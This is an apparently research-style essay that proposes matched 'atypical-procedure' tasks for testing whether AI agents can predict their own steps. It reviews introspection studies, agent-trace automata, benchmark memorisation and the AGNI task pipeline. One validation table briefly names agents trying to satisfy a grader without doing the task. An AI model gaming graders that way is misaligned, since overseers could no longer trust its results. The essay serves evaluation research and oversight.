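# Atypical-procedure tasks as a test of whether AI agents can predict their own steps

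## Why a correct prediction on an ordinary task shows little

An atypical-procedure task is one that an AI agent can solve, but on which the usual method fails at one or more identifiable steps. Such tasks can be used to test whether agents can predict their own steps. An experimenter asks the agent what it is going to do, lets it work, and compares its answer with the record of what it did. On an ordinary task, a correct prediction shows little about this ability, because a person who knew only what kind of task it was would often give the same answer. The complete test is still a proposal. Researchers have tried its parts separately, in work on software tasks, agent behaviour and the self-knowledge of language models, but no published study appears to have combined them.

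### Agents, traces and step predictions

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a command or a tool call, and reading the result. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools and instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The trace is the recorded sequence of actions and results. In a programming task, it might contain a search for a file, the file's contents, an edit, a command that runs the tests, and the tests' output.

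A step prediction is a checkable statement, made before acting, about an intermediate action the agent will take, such as "I will run the tests after editing the parser". "I will fix the bug" does not qualify because it is about the outcome, and "I will be careful" does not qualify because no entry in a trace could confirm or refute it. A prediction is correct if the agent goes on to do what it predicted, whether or not that was the right step. An agent that names the right step and then takes a wrong one has made a false prediction.

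If an agent could reliably predict its own steps, its supervisor could object to a step before it happened instead of finding it in the trace afterwards. But the more easily the agent could have made a correct prediction without considering the task, the less that prediction should raise the supervisor's trust.

### A bug in a date parser

In an invented example, an agent is asked to fix a function that misreads some dates in a software project, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works. The usual procedure for most bugs of this sort is to find the function in src/ (the conventional directory for source code), edit the file, and run the tests. Anyone with a little programming experience could write down these steps without opening the project.

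Now suppose that another version of the project has the same bug, goal and tests, but a generator program writes the files in src/ from templates at every build. If an agent edits the file in src/, the next build will overwrite the repair, so the agent has to edit the template and run the generator instead. Two such versions, one ordinary and one atypical, make a matched pair. The edit is the divergence step, the first step at which the correct procedure differs from the usual one.

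The agent must have some way of finding this out, such as a comment at the top of the parser file saying that a program generated it, or a build configuration that names the templates. A cue is information like this, from which the agent can work out that it needs to depart from the usual procedure. Without a cue, a correct prediction on the atypical version would only be luck.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

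There are at least two ways in which an agent could arrive at a correct step prediction. It may have worked out what this particular project requires (task-specific planning), or it may have produced the standard list of steps for bug fixes (recitation). How strongly a correct prediction favours planning over recitation is a matter of how much more probable it is on the one account than on the other:

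P(correct prediction | task-specific planning) / P(correct prediction | recitation of the usual procedure)

This quantity is a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of planning before the prediction by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Invented numbers can illustrate the contrast. On the ordinary date-parser task, the agent correctly predicts that it will run the tests. Suppose a planning agent would make this correct prediction 95% of the time and a reciting agent 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. On the atypical version, the agent correctly predicts that it will edit the template. Suppose a planning agent would make this prediction only 70% of the time, because it has to notice the cue and draw the right conclusion from it, and a reciting agent 5% of the time. The ratio is 0.70/0.05, or 14. An observer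 who started at even odds would be about 51% confident that the agent was planning after the ordinary prediction, and about 93% confident after the atypical one.

Many ordinary tasks could in principle make up for one atypical task, but on these numbers it would take 49 correct predictions in a row to match a single prediction of "edit the template", and even a planning agent would get all 49 right only about 8% of the time. The calculation also treats the 49 predictions as independent, which they are unlikely to be in practice, since an agent that recites the usual procedure on one bug fix will presumably recite it on the next.

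The ratio of 14 is high mainly because its denominator, the generic predictor's 5% success rate, is low. If the planning agent's success rate fell by half, to 35%, the ratio would still be 7. But if generated source files were common enough in the model's training text that a stock answer about bug fixes mentioned templates 20% of the time, the ratio would drop to 3.5 with no change in the agent's planning. A designer of such tasks therefore needs to measure how often a generic predictor, which predicts steps from the kind of task alone, without the cue, would be right. Measurement is necessary because what looks unusual to the designer may be routine in the traces of real agents.

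The ratio also applies to each step separately, not to the task as a whole. The agent will still run the tests at the end of the atypical version, so predicting that step correctly is about as weak as evidence there as on the ordinary version. An agent could predict four of five steps correctly on an atypical task but get the edit wrong, and so show no sign of planning. Mispredicting the edit is evidence against planning. With the invented numbers, the ratio for that miss is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers the probability of planning from 50% to roughly 24%.

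### The precedent in psychology

Psychologists found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which participants explained their own judgments and choices. They concluded that such explanations come mostly from shared theories about what causes what, not from direct observation of the mental process. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

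People in the stocking experiment got their reasons wrong. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, reported by Nisbett and Wilson, is more instructive about step predictions because people got their reasons right. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee during her interview, and said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured each factor's true effect by comparing the ratings of participants who had and had not received it. A separate group of observers, who never saw the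 file, answered abstract questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would influence how much they liked her.

For the intelligence rating, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated .98, so the participants' accuracy doesn't show insight into their own judgment. It is common knowledge that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent, and people can report this without looking inward. For the other ratings, where the real influences were less obvious, the participants' correlations were −.31 (liking), .14 (sympathy) and .11 (flexibility), and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a verbal report should count as awareness only if it "exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have only a general description of the situation.

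Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can state, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to various indicators. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals could have stated the weights before seeing a single case, because their training had taught them what the weights should be. A correct forecast would then show that they remembered their training. Nisbett and Wilson proposed measuring how much a person's own report adds to a prediction based on what the average practitioner does. The same concern applies to agents, and the generic predictor provides this baseline when testing them.

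In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute and had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the participants did have access to their mental processes. The experiment's design is also a reason for some caution, since each correlation compares group averages across just five factors, and averages can hide what individuals knew. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that a match between participants and observers is poor evidence that participants lack access, because the two groups might reach the same right answer by different routes.

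Nisbett and Wilson gave part of an answer in their 1977 paper. Under their observer criterion, reports more accurate than the observers' would count against their thesis. If the reports are no better than the observers', they argued, there is no need to assume that the reports come from a private source. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that no such source exists, but I think it is the right one to keep, because equal accuracy leaves that question open.

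More recent evidence suggests that people can sometimes describe how they made their choices more accurately than observers can. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given to each attribute. The reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 with those from a statistical model fitted to the choices. Observers saw every choice a participant had made and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower. The researchers consider direct introspection a plausible but unproven explanation.

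The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that their own studies did not rule out accurate reports from people warned in this way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study concerned the causes of a decision, and that people can be unaware of those causes while still being aware of the deciding itself. A step prediction concerns what an agent will do, not why, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own plans better than observers do. Their pessimism about human self-report therefore does not apply to agents without qualification, though the comparison with an outsider still does.

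### Three claims that a correct prediction might support

A correct prediction of "edit the template" might be evidence that the agent used the details of this task, that it formed a plan before acting, or that it has knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. The ratio of 14 directly supports only the claim about details, even though its numerator contains the word "planning", because it compares an agent that took account of the project with one that recited a stock answer. The matched pair strengthens this evidence, since an agent that always said "template" out of habit would be wrong on the ordinary version. If the agent's predictions and actions both change with the cue, it is unlikely to be reciting a stock answer.

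A correct prediction also doesn't show that the agent already had a plan, since the question may have prompted the answer. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar worry about experiments on learning, where an interviewer's questions could lead participants to notice a connection they had missed. An agent may look for the cue only because someone asks what it will do. It may also work out that it needs the template when it answers, then work this out again from scratch when it reaches the edit. The prediction and the action would then agree because both depend on the same cue, not because a lasting plan connects them.

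The most demanding of the three claims is that the agent knows something about itself that outsiders do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* distinguishes two ways of learning about one's own mind: the way one learns about other minds, for instance from patterns of past behaviour, and a way that no one else can use. To test for the second way, an experimenter needs a different model or a person to predict what the agent will do, given the same task information. A competent programmer who read the comment in the parser file would also answer "edit the template". The agent's prediction could therefore be excellent evidence that it used the cue without being evidence of special self-knowledge.

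*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test of this form, in which a model must predict properties of its own outputs better than another model can from the same prompt. Success is open to interpretation, since the model might simulate its response and read the answer off the simulation. Results on self-knowledge are mixed so far. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that asking models about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour about as well as asking the model about itself.

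In the date-parser example, an agent's advantage over outsiders in predicting its own steps would be easiest to see where it makes a mistake. Suppose it tends to edit src/ first, even with the cue in view, and edits the template only after a build has erased its changes. A programmer who knew the project but not this agent would predict that it edits the template first. If the agent correctly predicted that it would start with src/, the experimenter would learn something that the task description alone did not contain, although an outsider who had studied the agent's earlier traces might have predicted it too.

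## How far the usual procedure predicts an agent's steps

An agent's step predictions are judged against generic predictors, some of which are much stronger than others. The simplest always predicts the action that is most common in traces of agents doing ordinary tasks of the same kind. An agent that beats this predictor has done more than name common actions, but it may have done so only by knowing the usual order of steps, such as running tests after edits.

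A transition table covers that case. For each kind of step, it lists how often each other kind came next, so it captures the habitual order as well as the habitual actions. An agent that predicts its steps more accurately than the table does is not relying only on which step usually comes next.

Language models make stronger predictors than tables built from past traces, since they can draw on what programmers have written about their work. A model can list the steps it expects when told only that the job is to fix a bug in a Python project with tests. Its list will mention templates if generated source files are familiar enough for that to be a stock answer, while a table built from a few hundred traces may not contain a single case. If an agent predicts its own steps more accurately than this model does, it is unlikely to be just reciting the usual procedure.

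The hardest generic predictor to beat is a model given the whole task except the cue. In the date-parser example, it would get the bug report, the project's name and its files, without the comment at the top of the parser or the build setting that names the templates. If the agent beats this predictor, its success is unlikely to come from memory of the project or from accidental hints, such as a folder called templates/. Removing the cue takes care, because a partly removed cue still reveals the answer, and a clumsy removal may leave a project that makes no sense. The predictor should also use the same model as the agent, since another model may have memorized different projects.

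### Transition tables from real traces

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built transition tables from twelve public collections of traces. Their tables are finite-state machines, or automata, which are sets of states joined by labelled arrows.

The researchers first turn every message in a trace into an activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action label or a command, or if there is neither, the sender's role and the type of content. For SWE-agent, a coding agent with 2,000 traces in the study, they sort 175 raw commands into seven categories, including search, navigate, edit and execute. The results the computer returns also get symbols.

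The researchers then arrange the sequences in a tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a branch, and merge all points reached by the same symbol. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the two searches become one state, and the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. Finally, they drop any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

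The resulting automata have between 7 and 43 states. These sizes follow from the method, which assigns one state to each of the 6 to 42 symbols and adds a start state. A finer set of symbols would have produced a larger automaton from the same traces, so the number of states doesn't show how simple the agents are.

To turn an automaton into a predictor, Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of each next symbol a from the current state q:

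P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (N(q) + α|A|)

Here C(q, a) is the number of times a followed q in the training traces, N(q) is the number of continuations from q, and |A| is the number of symbols. The constant α, which they set to 1, keeps unseen transitions from having zero probability. Suppose there are 24 symbols and the traces contain 76 continuations from "edit", of which 60 were "execute". The estimated probability is then 61/100 for "execute" and 1/100 for each symbol that never followed "edit".

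Their measure of predictive quality is cross-entropy, the average surprise over the T steps of a trace:

CE = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

A step predicted with probability 0.61 contributes about 0.7 bits, and one predicted with probability 0.01 contributes about 6.6 bits. Lower scores are better, and 1 bit per step is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Averaged over five datasets, the frequency predictor scored 2.44 bits and the automaton 0.93, while the best method that added a trained model scored 0.73. On all twelve datasets, the automaton scored within 0.0009 bits of an ordinary table of which symbol follows which, so the two are practically identical as next-step predictors.

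### How much of the predictability is turn-taking

Cho and colleagues found that knowing the previous symbol cut the uncertainty about the next one by 51% in SWE-agent, 56% in Mind2Web and 68% in SWE-smith, the three datasets where they measured this. They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the action just before it. I think the figures support a weaker conclusion, at least for SWE-agent.

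In the SWE-agent traces, 49.9% of the symbols are messages to the agent, mostly the results of its commands. Agent and computer take turns, so the previous symbol almost always shows whose turn is next. If they alternated strictly, knowing whose turn it is would reduce uncertainty by one bit. The measured uncertainty fell by 1.10 bits, from 2.16 to 1.06, so turn-taking could account for nearly all of the drop.

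On 22,288 held-out steps, the frequency predictor predicted 49.1% of symbols correctly and the automaton 65.7%. If the automaton was right about every incoming message, it was right about only about 32% of the agent's own actions. Always predicting "edit" on the agent's turns would do about as well, because edits make up a third of those actions. The automaton can hardly do anything else, because the symbol just before an agent's action is nearly always the computer's reply, and by then the automaton no longer has a record of the agent's last action.

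Prediction improves with a longer memory. A small neural network that could look back over as many as 50 symbols reached 85.0% on a test set of the same size, or about 70% of the agent's own actions by the same rough arithmetic. This is probably the best available figure for how well the usual procedure predicts a coding agent's steps at the level of "search" or "edit", and it suggests that a baseline table should use the agent's previous action and leave out the replies. However, the network was given the true history up to each step, including everything that had gone wrong so far. An agent that predicts its steps before starting has no such history, so its baseline shouldn't either. Whole runs are also much less regular than single steps, as the 2,000 SWE-agent traces contained 1,730 different sequences.

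### The comparison with workflow memory

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the automaton could help a language model predict the next step. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the trace so far and either a set of workflows or the automaton's next-step probabilities with 15 common continuations. The workflows came from the method in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), which uses a language model to extract common routines from past experience and adds them to an agent's memory. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of steps where the model's guess matched the trace, and a dash means the comparison did not include that dataset.

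| Dataset | Domain | Traces | Symbols | Accuracy with workflows | Accuracy with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 74.7 | 100.0 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| WebArena | web | 8,337 | 24 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 52.9 | 65.1 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
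| ATBench | safety | 1,000 | 14 | 47.8 | 62.5 |
| OSWorld | desktop | 2,166 | 26 | 55.0 | 70.7 |
| AgentNet | desktop | 5,000 | 24 | – | – |
| Mind2Web | web | 500 | 7 | – | – |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | – | – |
| Who_and_When | multi-agent | 184 | 8 | – | – |

The automaton did best on all eight datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on six. Its benefit depended heavily on how it was presented to the model. On the retail dataset, the model scored 27.6% with no extra context, 65.1% with the short list of probabilities, and 52.2% when the prompt included the entire automaton, slightly below its score with the workflows. The researchers used this dataset to choose the format, so the other seven are a fairer test.

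The workflows may also have been weaker than they needed to be, because the researchers re-implemented the method, and their version finds workflows by aligning successful traces instead of asking a language model to extract them. The perfect score on SWE-smith is hard to believe, because the researchers estimate that 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol remain there once the previous one is known, and the neural network scored 85.8%.

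The predicted steps here also include turn-taking. In one sample prompt, the agent has just looked up a customer's order, and the correct next symbol is the tool's reply. The model wrongly guessed that the agent would speak when it was given the workflows, but answered correctly when it was given the automaton, which shows that a reply follows this tool call 100% of the time. This counts as a success in next-step prediction, although the tool's reply isn't an action by the agent.

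### Permitted and predicted sequences

The highest numbers in the study are for a different measure, replay fitness, which is the fraction of symbols in a trace that the automaton can follow. All twelve automata scored at least 0.997 on held-out traces.

Replay fitness measures whether an automaton permits a sequence, and a permitted sequence may still be unlikely. In the SWE-agent automaton, the busiest state has 15 outgoing transitions, and a trace can take any of them and still get a perfect score. One rival method produced a single-state automaton that accepts everything, and it also scored 1.000. The automata of Cho and colleagues rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones on the datasets tested. But they accept any trace whose adjacent pairs of symbols have all appeared before, so a step can fit perfectly even if nobody would have predicted it.

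Cho and colleagues compared traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tau2-bench customer-service tasks. An automaton built from all four models' traces replays each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. When the automaton is built from one model's traces and tested on another's, average fitness is 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. That seems right for the set of permitted moves, since all four models had the same tools and turn-taking rules. But the models differed in how often they made each move, and a baseline depends on those frequencies. An experimenter who builds a transition table from another model's traces should therefore check the table against the agent's own traces.

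### The effect of grain

A prediction's level of detail, or grain, can decide the result of a test. In the date-parser example, suppose the agent predicts that it will edit the template and run the generator, and then does so. With the symbols Cho and colleagues used for SWE-agent, editing the template and editing the parser in src/ would both be "edit", and running the generator and running the tests would presumably both be "execute", so the record would not show the divergence step.

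The prediction that the agent will edit the template has a likelihood ratio of 14. Scoring it only as "it will edit a file" lowers the ratio to about 1, because a planning agent and a reciting agent would both almost always predict a file edit for a bug fix.

An agent can also predict numbers of files while knowing almost nothing about the task. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues, need edits to only one file. An agent that had not read the issue would therefore usually be right if it predicted "I will change exactly one file." In the tasks that GPT-5 solved, it opened an average of 2.15 files, and it opened no more than three in 88.0% of those tasks, so "I will look at only a few files" is not much more likely to be wrong.

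One way to handle different levels of detail in a prediction is to score the parts of an action separately. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains agents to predict their own next tool call and scores the tool's name first. The arguments, meaning the details passed to the tool, earn credit only if the name is right. A missing argument scores zero, and an extra one adds nothing. *SPORK* (2026), which tests whether a model can guess its next tool call early enough to start the call ahead of time, also reports tool names separately from exact arguments. The separation matters most for coding agents, because when an agent does everything through a command line, the tool's name is the same at every step and only the arguments differ.

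A prediction can also be too detailed. An agent that planned the template edit perfectly might still fail to predict the line number or the exact wording of the command, and scoring at that level would count good planning as failure. A sensible choice is the least detailed level at which the two versions of a matched pair have different correct answers. In the date-parser example, this is whether the agent edits the template or the generated file.

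### Memory of a project and knowledge of a procedure

Asking for fine-grained predictions doesn't stop a model from relying on what it remembers of a project it has seen before. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a software repository and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix had changed. Because some issues mention the path, the researchers also reported accuracy on the issues that contained no file paths or import statements. The table gives the range across the ten models, taken from the paper's charts.

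| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Popular repositories outside SWE-bench | 46–56% | 31–47% |
| C# repositories | 20–36% | 6–25% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76%. The paper's text gives the highest score on outside repositories as 53%, slightly below the chart's figure. A generic predictor that names the exact file in half to three-quarters of cases without opening the project is a much stronger baseline than any table of steps such as "search" and "edit".

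Liang and colleagues think the models remember both particular benchmark tasks and the repositories they come from. Their charts support memory of tasks better than memory of repositories. If the models had simply known these repositories unusually well, they should have kept most of their advantage on newer issues from the same code, but they did about as well on those issues as on outside projects. In an experiment that gives further evidence of task memory, eight models saw only the code leading up to each fix and reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. The outside projects aren't a memory-free baseline, since they include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, whose layout the models have probably learned too.

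Knowing a workflow is different from remembering a particular project. A programmer who knows the workflow for bug fixes can apply it to an unfamiliar project, but only one who remembers the project can name the date parser's file without looking, and she may also recall that a program generates it. If the date parser belonged to a well-known project, a model might likewise predict "edit the template" from memory, without noticing the cue. A baseline that covered only the workflow might then put the chance of a correct answer without the cue at 5% when it was really 80%. With the correct figure, the supposed ratio of 14 would disappear. Giving the model the project's name and files in the baseline would reveal the error.

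Newer models have the same problem. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models SWE-bench Verified issues piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. Human experts checked the models' responses for details that the prompt had not supplied. They found such details in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and in more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The 65% includes cases where a model named only an affected file or function, and some of those may have been good guesses.

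The researchers then disguised the projects while keeping their behaviour the same. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the bug. The agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming was the most harmful individual change. The agents also took more steps, over 80% of the extra ones to explore the project. Familiarity therefore affects which steps an agent takes as well as whether it succeeds, since an agent that knows the layout can skip much of the search.

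An experimenter can rename a project's files to separate two sources of a correct prediction, knowledge of the workflow and memory of file names, because only the first should still help after the renaming. Renaming may have side effects, though. On tasks created after the models' release, Chen and colleagues found that it did not reduce success rates but made the agents take more steps. The models may have known the older code around the new issues, or the substitute names may have been harder to navigate by. An experimenter who uses renaming should therefore apply it to both versions of a matched pair and to the version shown to the generic predictor.

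## How to build a task whose correct procedure is unusual

To make an atypical-procedure task, a designer has to change something the usual procedure relies on, while keeping the goal the same and the task solvable. Renaming a project's files, for example, doesn't change the procedure for fixing a bug. In the date-parser example, the usual procedure relies on the file in src/ being the original copy of the code. Other procedures rely on a file's name, an empty starting state, permission to write to a folder, or a command doing what it normally does.

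### Six kinds of change

Programmers tend to name a file after what it contains, so a generic predictor given a bug in the date parser will probably predict that the agent edits a file called something like dates.py. An unusual file layout can make that prediction wrong. One of the changes in *RepoMirage* renames the file that needs fixing and puts a folder with its old name in its place. A short file in the folder loads the renamed code, so the program works as before. The change also adds fake files nearby that closely resemble the real one but never run. The divergence step is the edit, because the agent has to work out which file the program loads and change that one.

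A task can also require a tool that few people would think of first. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent counts the log lines that contain ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The obvious tool is grep, the standard command for searching text, and a generic predictor should predict it. In the altered version, the logs are in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters of these words. A plain search reports a count of zero, with no error message. The agent has to decode the files before it counts, for instance with a few lines of Python, so decoding is the divergence step.

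Some tasks are unusual because they need an extra step. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that agents often assume they are starting from a default or empty state, so they buy redundant products. A designer could turn this into a matched pair of shopping tasks, one with an empty basket and one with a basket that already holds half the order. A generic prediction would be that the agent starts by adding the items on the list, but in the second task the agent should check the basket first.

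A task that reverses the usual order of steps is harder to score. Most software projects require installing the packages they depend on before building the program. Suppose one project's build writes the list of packages to install, so the build has to come first. A generic predictor would name both steps but in the wrong order. A scorer who checked only whether each predicted step occurred in the trace would still give it full marks.

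Singh and colleagues' example of a changed permission is an agent that saves its output in a folder called /workspace, which the altered version makes read-only. The generic prediction is that the agent writes the file straight away, but it has to restore write access first. An administrator account on Linux can usually write to a folder whatever its permission settings, so the change may do nothing unless the agent runs as an ordinary user. A locked folder may also be a boundary that the agent ought to respect, so the task should make clear that the agent may change permissions. Otherwise, stopping to ask would be sensible, but the success check would count it as failure.

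Finally, a familiar tool may behave differently than usual. In another task from Singh and colleagues, the agent packs two log files, app.log and error.log, into an archive with no folder names, and then extracts error.log. The standard command is tar, but in the altered version, an environment setting called TAR_OPTIONS makes tar add "raw/" to the front of every name it stores. The archive then contains raw/error.log, so extracting error.log fails. A generic prediction that the agent runs tar to create the archive is true in both versions. The divergence step is clearing the setting, so a prediction counts only if it mentions the setting.

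*AutoTool* (2025) gives examples of such wrong predictions from a working system. To make fewer calls to the language model, the system chooses some of an agent's next actions from sequences that were frequent in the past. Its recorded failures include actions whose preconditions were not met and actions that extended a common pattern too far. In one case, the agent wasted a step on an action for which the environment returned "Nothing happens".

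### From a successful trace to an altered task

A designer who invents such changes by hand may pick something the agent never relied on. Singh and colleagues start from the agent's own successful traces instead. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), works on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a Linux machine. They write a task as

T = (I, E, G)

where I is the instruction, E is the environment and G is the grader. The environment is typically a Docker container, a self-contained package of files and software that behaves like a separate machine. The grader is a set of scripts that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A successful trace τ depends on a set of assumptions, A(τ, E), that the instruction does not guarantee. AGNI picks one of them, α, and changes E into a new environment E′ in which α is false. The result is two tasks, (I, E, G) and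 (I, E′, G), with the same instruction and the same grader, which is what a matched pair requires. In the date-parser example, I is the bug report, G is the set of tests, and α is the assumption that the file in src/ is the original.

The assumptions depend on the trace, so they can differ between agents doing the same task. If one agent counts log lines with grep and another routinely decodes the files in Python, only the first assumes that grep can read them.

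AGNI first has a solver model attempt the ordinary task eight times, and drops the task if no attempt succeeds. An analyser model then reads the instruction, environment, grader, a reference solution and all eight traces, with the passing ones labelled. It lists the assumptions it finds. For each one, it gives the evidence, the traces that relied on it, why it might break, and what an agent would then need to notice or do differently.

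The next stage is to choose an assumption to invalidate. AGNI sorts the possibilities into four dimensions:

- Perception covers what the agent observes, such as which files exist and where they are.
- Control covers how the agent can act, including the available tools and the form of their commands.
- Constraints cover what is permitted or feasible, such as permissions and memory limits.
- Dynamics cover how the environment responds to an action.

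The renamed file is a change in perception, the read-only folder is a change in constraints, and the tar setting is a change in dynamics. Extra and reversed steps don't have their own dimension because a change in any of the four dimensions can make them necessary. For each dimension that suits the task, a generator model writes five candidate changes. It also scores each one from 1 to 5 on how easy it is to implement and on how much it should alter the agent's behaviour. The pipeline filters the candidates by these scores, removes near-duplicates and alternates between dimensions when choosing which to build. It also records the rejected candidates and why they failed, and passes this list to the generator when requesting more.

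A model implements each candidate by writing the altered environment E′ and an adapted reference solution S′. If E′ doesn't build or S′ fails, the model gets the error message and one chance to fix its work. The surviving candidates then go through validation. The table lists all the conditions for acceptance, including the one on the ordinary task, and uses S for the old reference solution.

| Test | Condition for acceptance | What it screens out |
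|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task is solvable | At least one of eight attempts passes in E | Tasks already too hard to show an effect |
| Task is preserved | Same objective and success criterion, and no hint of the change in the instruction | A different task under the same name |
| Adapted solution works | G(S′, E′) = 1 | Changes that make the task impossible |
| Old solution fails | G(S, E′) = 0 | Changes that do not matter |
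| Solver can recover | At least one of eight new attempts passes in E′ | Tasks solvable only by someone who knows the change |
| Behaviour changes | Successful traces in E and E′ differ in the expected way | Changes with no visible effect on the procedure |
| Successes adapt | Every successful new trace deals with the change | Tasks with an easy way around it |
| No cheating | No new trace, passed or failed, tries to satisfy the grader without doing the task | Tasks with an exploitable grader |

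The main check is to test the two reference solutions. If S′ passes and S fails, the task is solvable and at least one ordinary way of solving it no longer works. S is only one script, so other ordinary solutions might still succeed. Requiring every successful trace to adapt catches some of these cases. In later runs with seven models, at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided the changed component, which suggests that such solutions are rare.

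The pipeline checks reference solutions by running code, but it relies on a language model to read the traces and judge changed behaviour, adaptation and cheating. GPT-5.5 played every role, from solver to judge, so it may miss the same problems when approving a change as when proposing it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot fully remove such biases.

### A blocked command and a saved Git decision

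In one worked case, the agent must start a server for MLflow, a program that keeps track of machine-learning models, and leave it running in the background, then train a small model and register it there. In the traces from the ordinary version, the agent starts the server with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. This assumes that nohup will start the server. In the altered version, a script also named nohup sits in a folder that the machine searches first, and this script does not launch the server. The agent can still start the server directly in the background.

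The divergence step is the launch command, and the wrong prediction is "it will start the server with nohup". But a generic predictor might equally say that the agent will start the server in the background with an ampersand, the usual symbol for this, which works in both versions. AGNI's tests do not show which of these a generic predictor would say. There is also more than one correct step, because the real nohup is still on the machine and the agent could also call it by its full path, or perhaps delete the script that blocks it.

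In the other case, a website's owner has lost some edits, and the agent must recover them from Git, the system that stores the project's history. The edits are a biography that mentions Stanford and a new page layout. Normally, when the agent combines the old and new versions, Git reports a conflict in the biography, and someone must choose the text. In the altered version, a Git feature called rerere reapplies an earlier decision to keep the old biography and marks the file as ready to save. The agent then has no conflict to resolve, but it needs an extra step to fetch the new biography from the history. A generic predictor would predict that the agent resolves the conflict and saves.

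The two versions of this second task differ in more ways than the notation indicates. To make the task work, the pipeline also rebuilt the project's history, simplified its earlier versions and added a named shortcut to the lost version. The shortcut could make the lost edits easier to find, so an agent might search differently in the two versions of the task for a reason unrelated to the saved decision. A designer can avoid this by using the rebuilt history in both and changing only the rerere setting.

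### Changes fixed in advance

Unlike AGNI, *RepoMirage* applies the same three changes to every project. The researchers rename the target file, reroute imports (the lines that load other code) through a chain of four intermediate files, and move constants, such as fixed numbers in a calculation, from the program into separate data files.

They validated each altered project in two ways. First they ran the tests that the original project already passed, to confirm that they had broken nothing. Then they applied the official bug fix to the original project, made their changes on top of it, and ran the tests for the bug. Success on both shows that a repaired program still works after the changes, but the researchers did not test whether someone who follows the usual procedure in the altered project would fail. An agent fixing a date calculation may never need to know that the program now loads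 a standard library through four files, and moving a constant matters only if the fix depends on it.

On the altered projects, the share of bugs that eight models fixed fell from 66.80% to 49.78% on average, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.77 to 13.24. The changes made the work harder, but the models still fixed about three-quarters as many bugs as before. To use these projects as a prediction test, we would need to know how many of those fixes required an unusual step, and we can't tell from these averages.

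Fixed changes have two advantages. The researchers make them with rules that operate on the structure of the code, so no language model has to judge whether a change is suitable. The same kind of change also appears in hundreds of projects, which makes results easy to pool. A designer could keep both advantages and add AGNI's test of the old solution by replaying the usual steps in each altered project and discarding any project where those steps still fix the bug.

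### What a prediction test needs beyond AGNI

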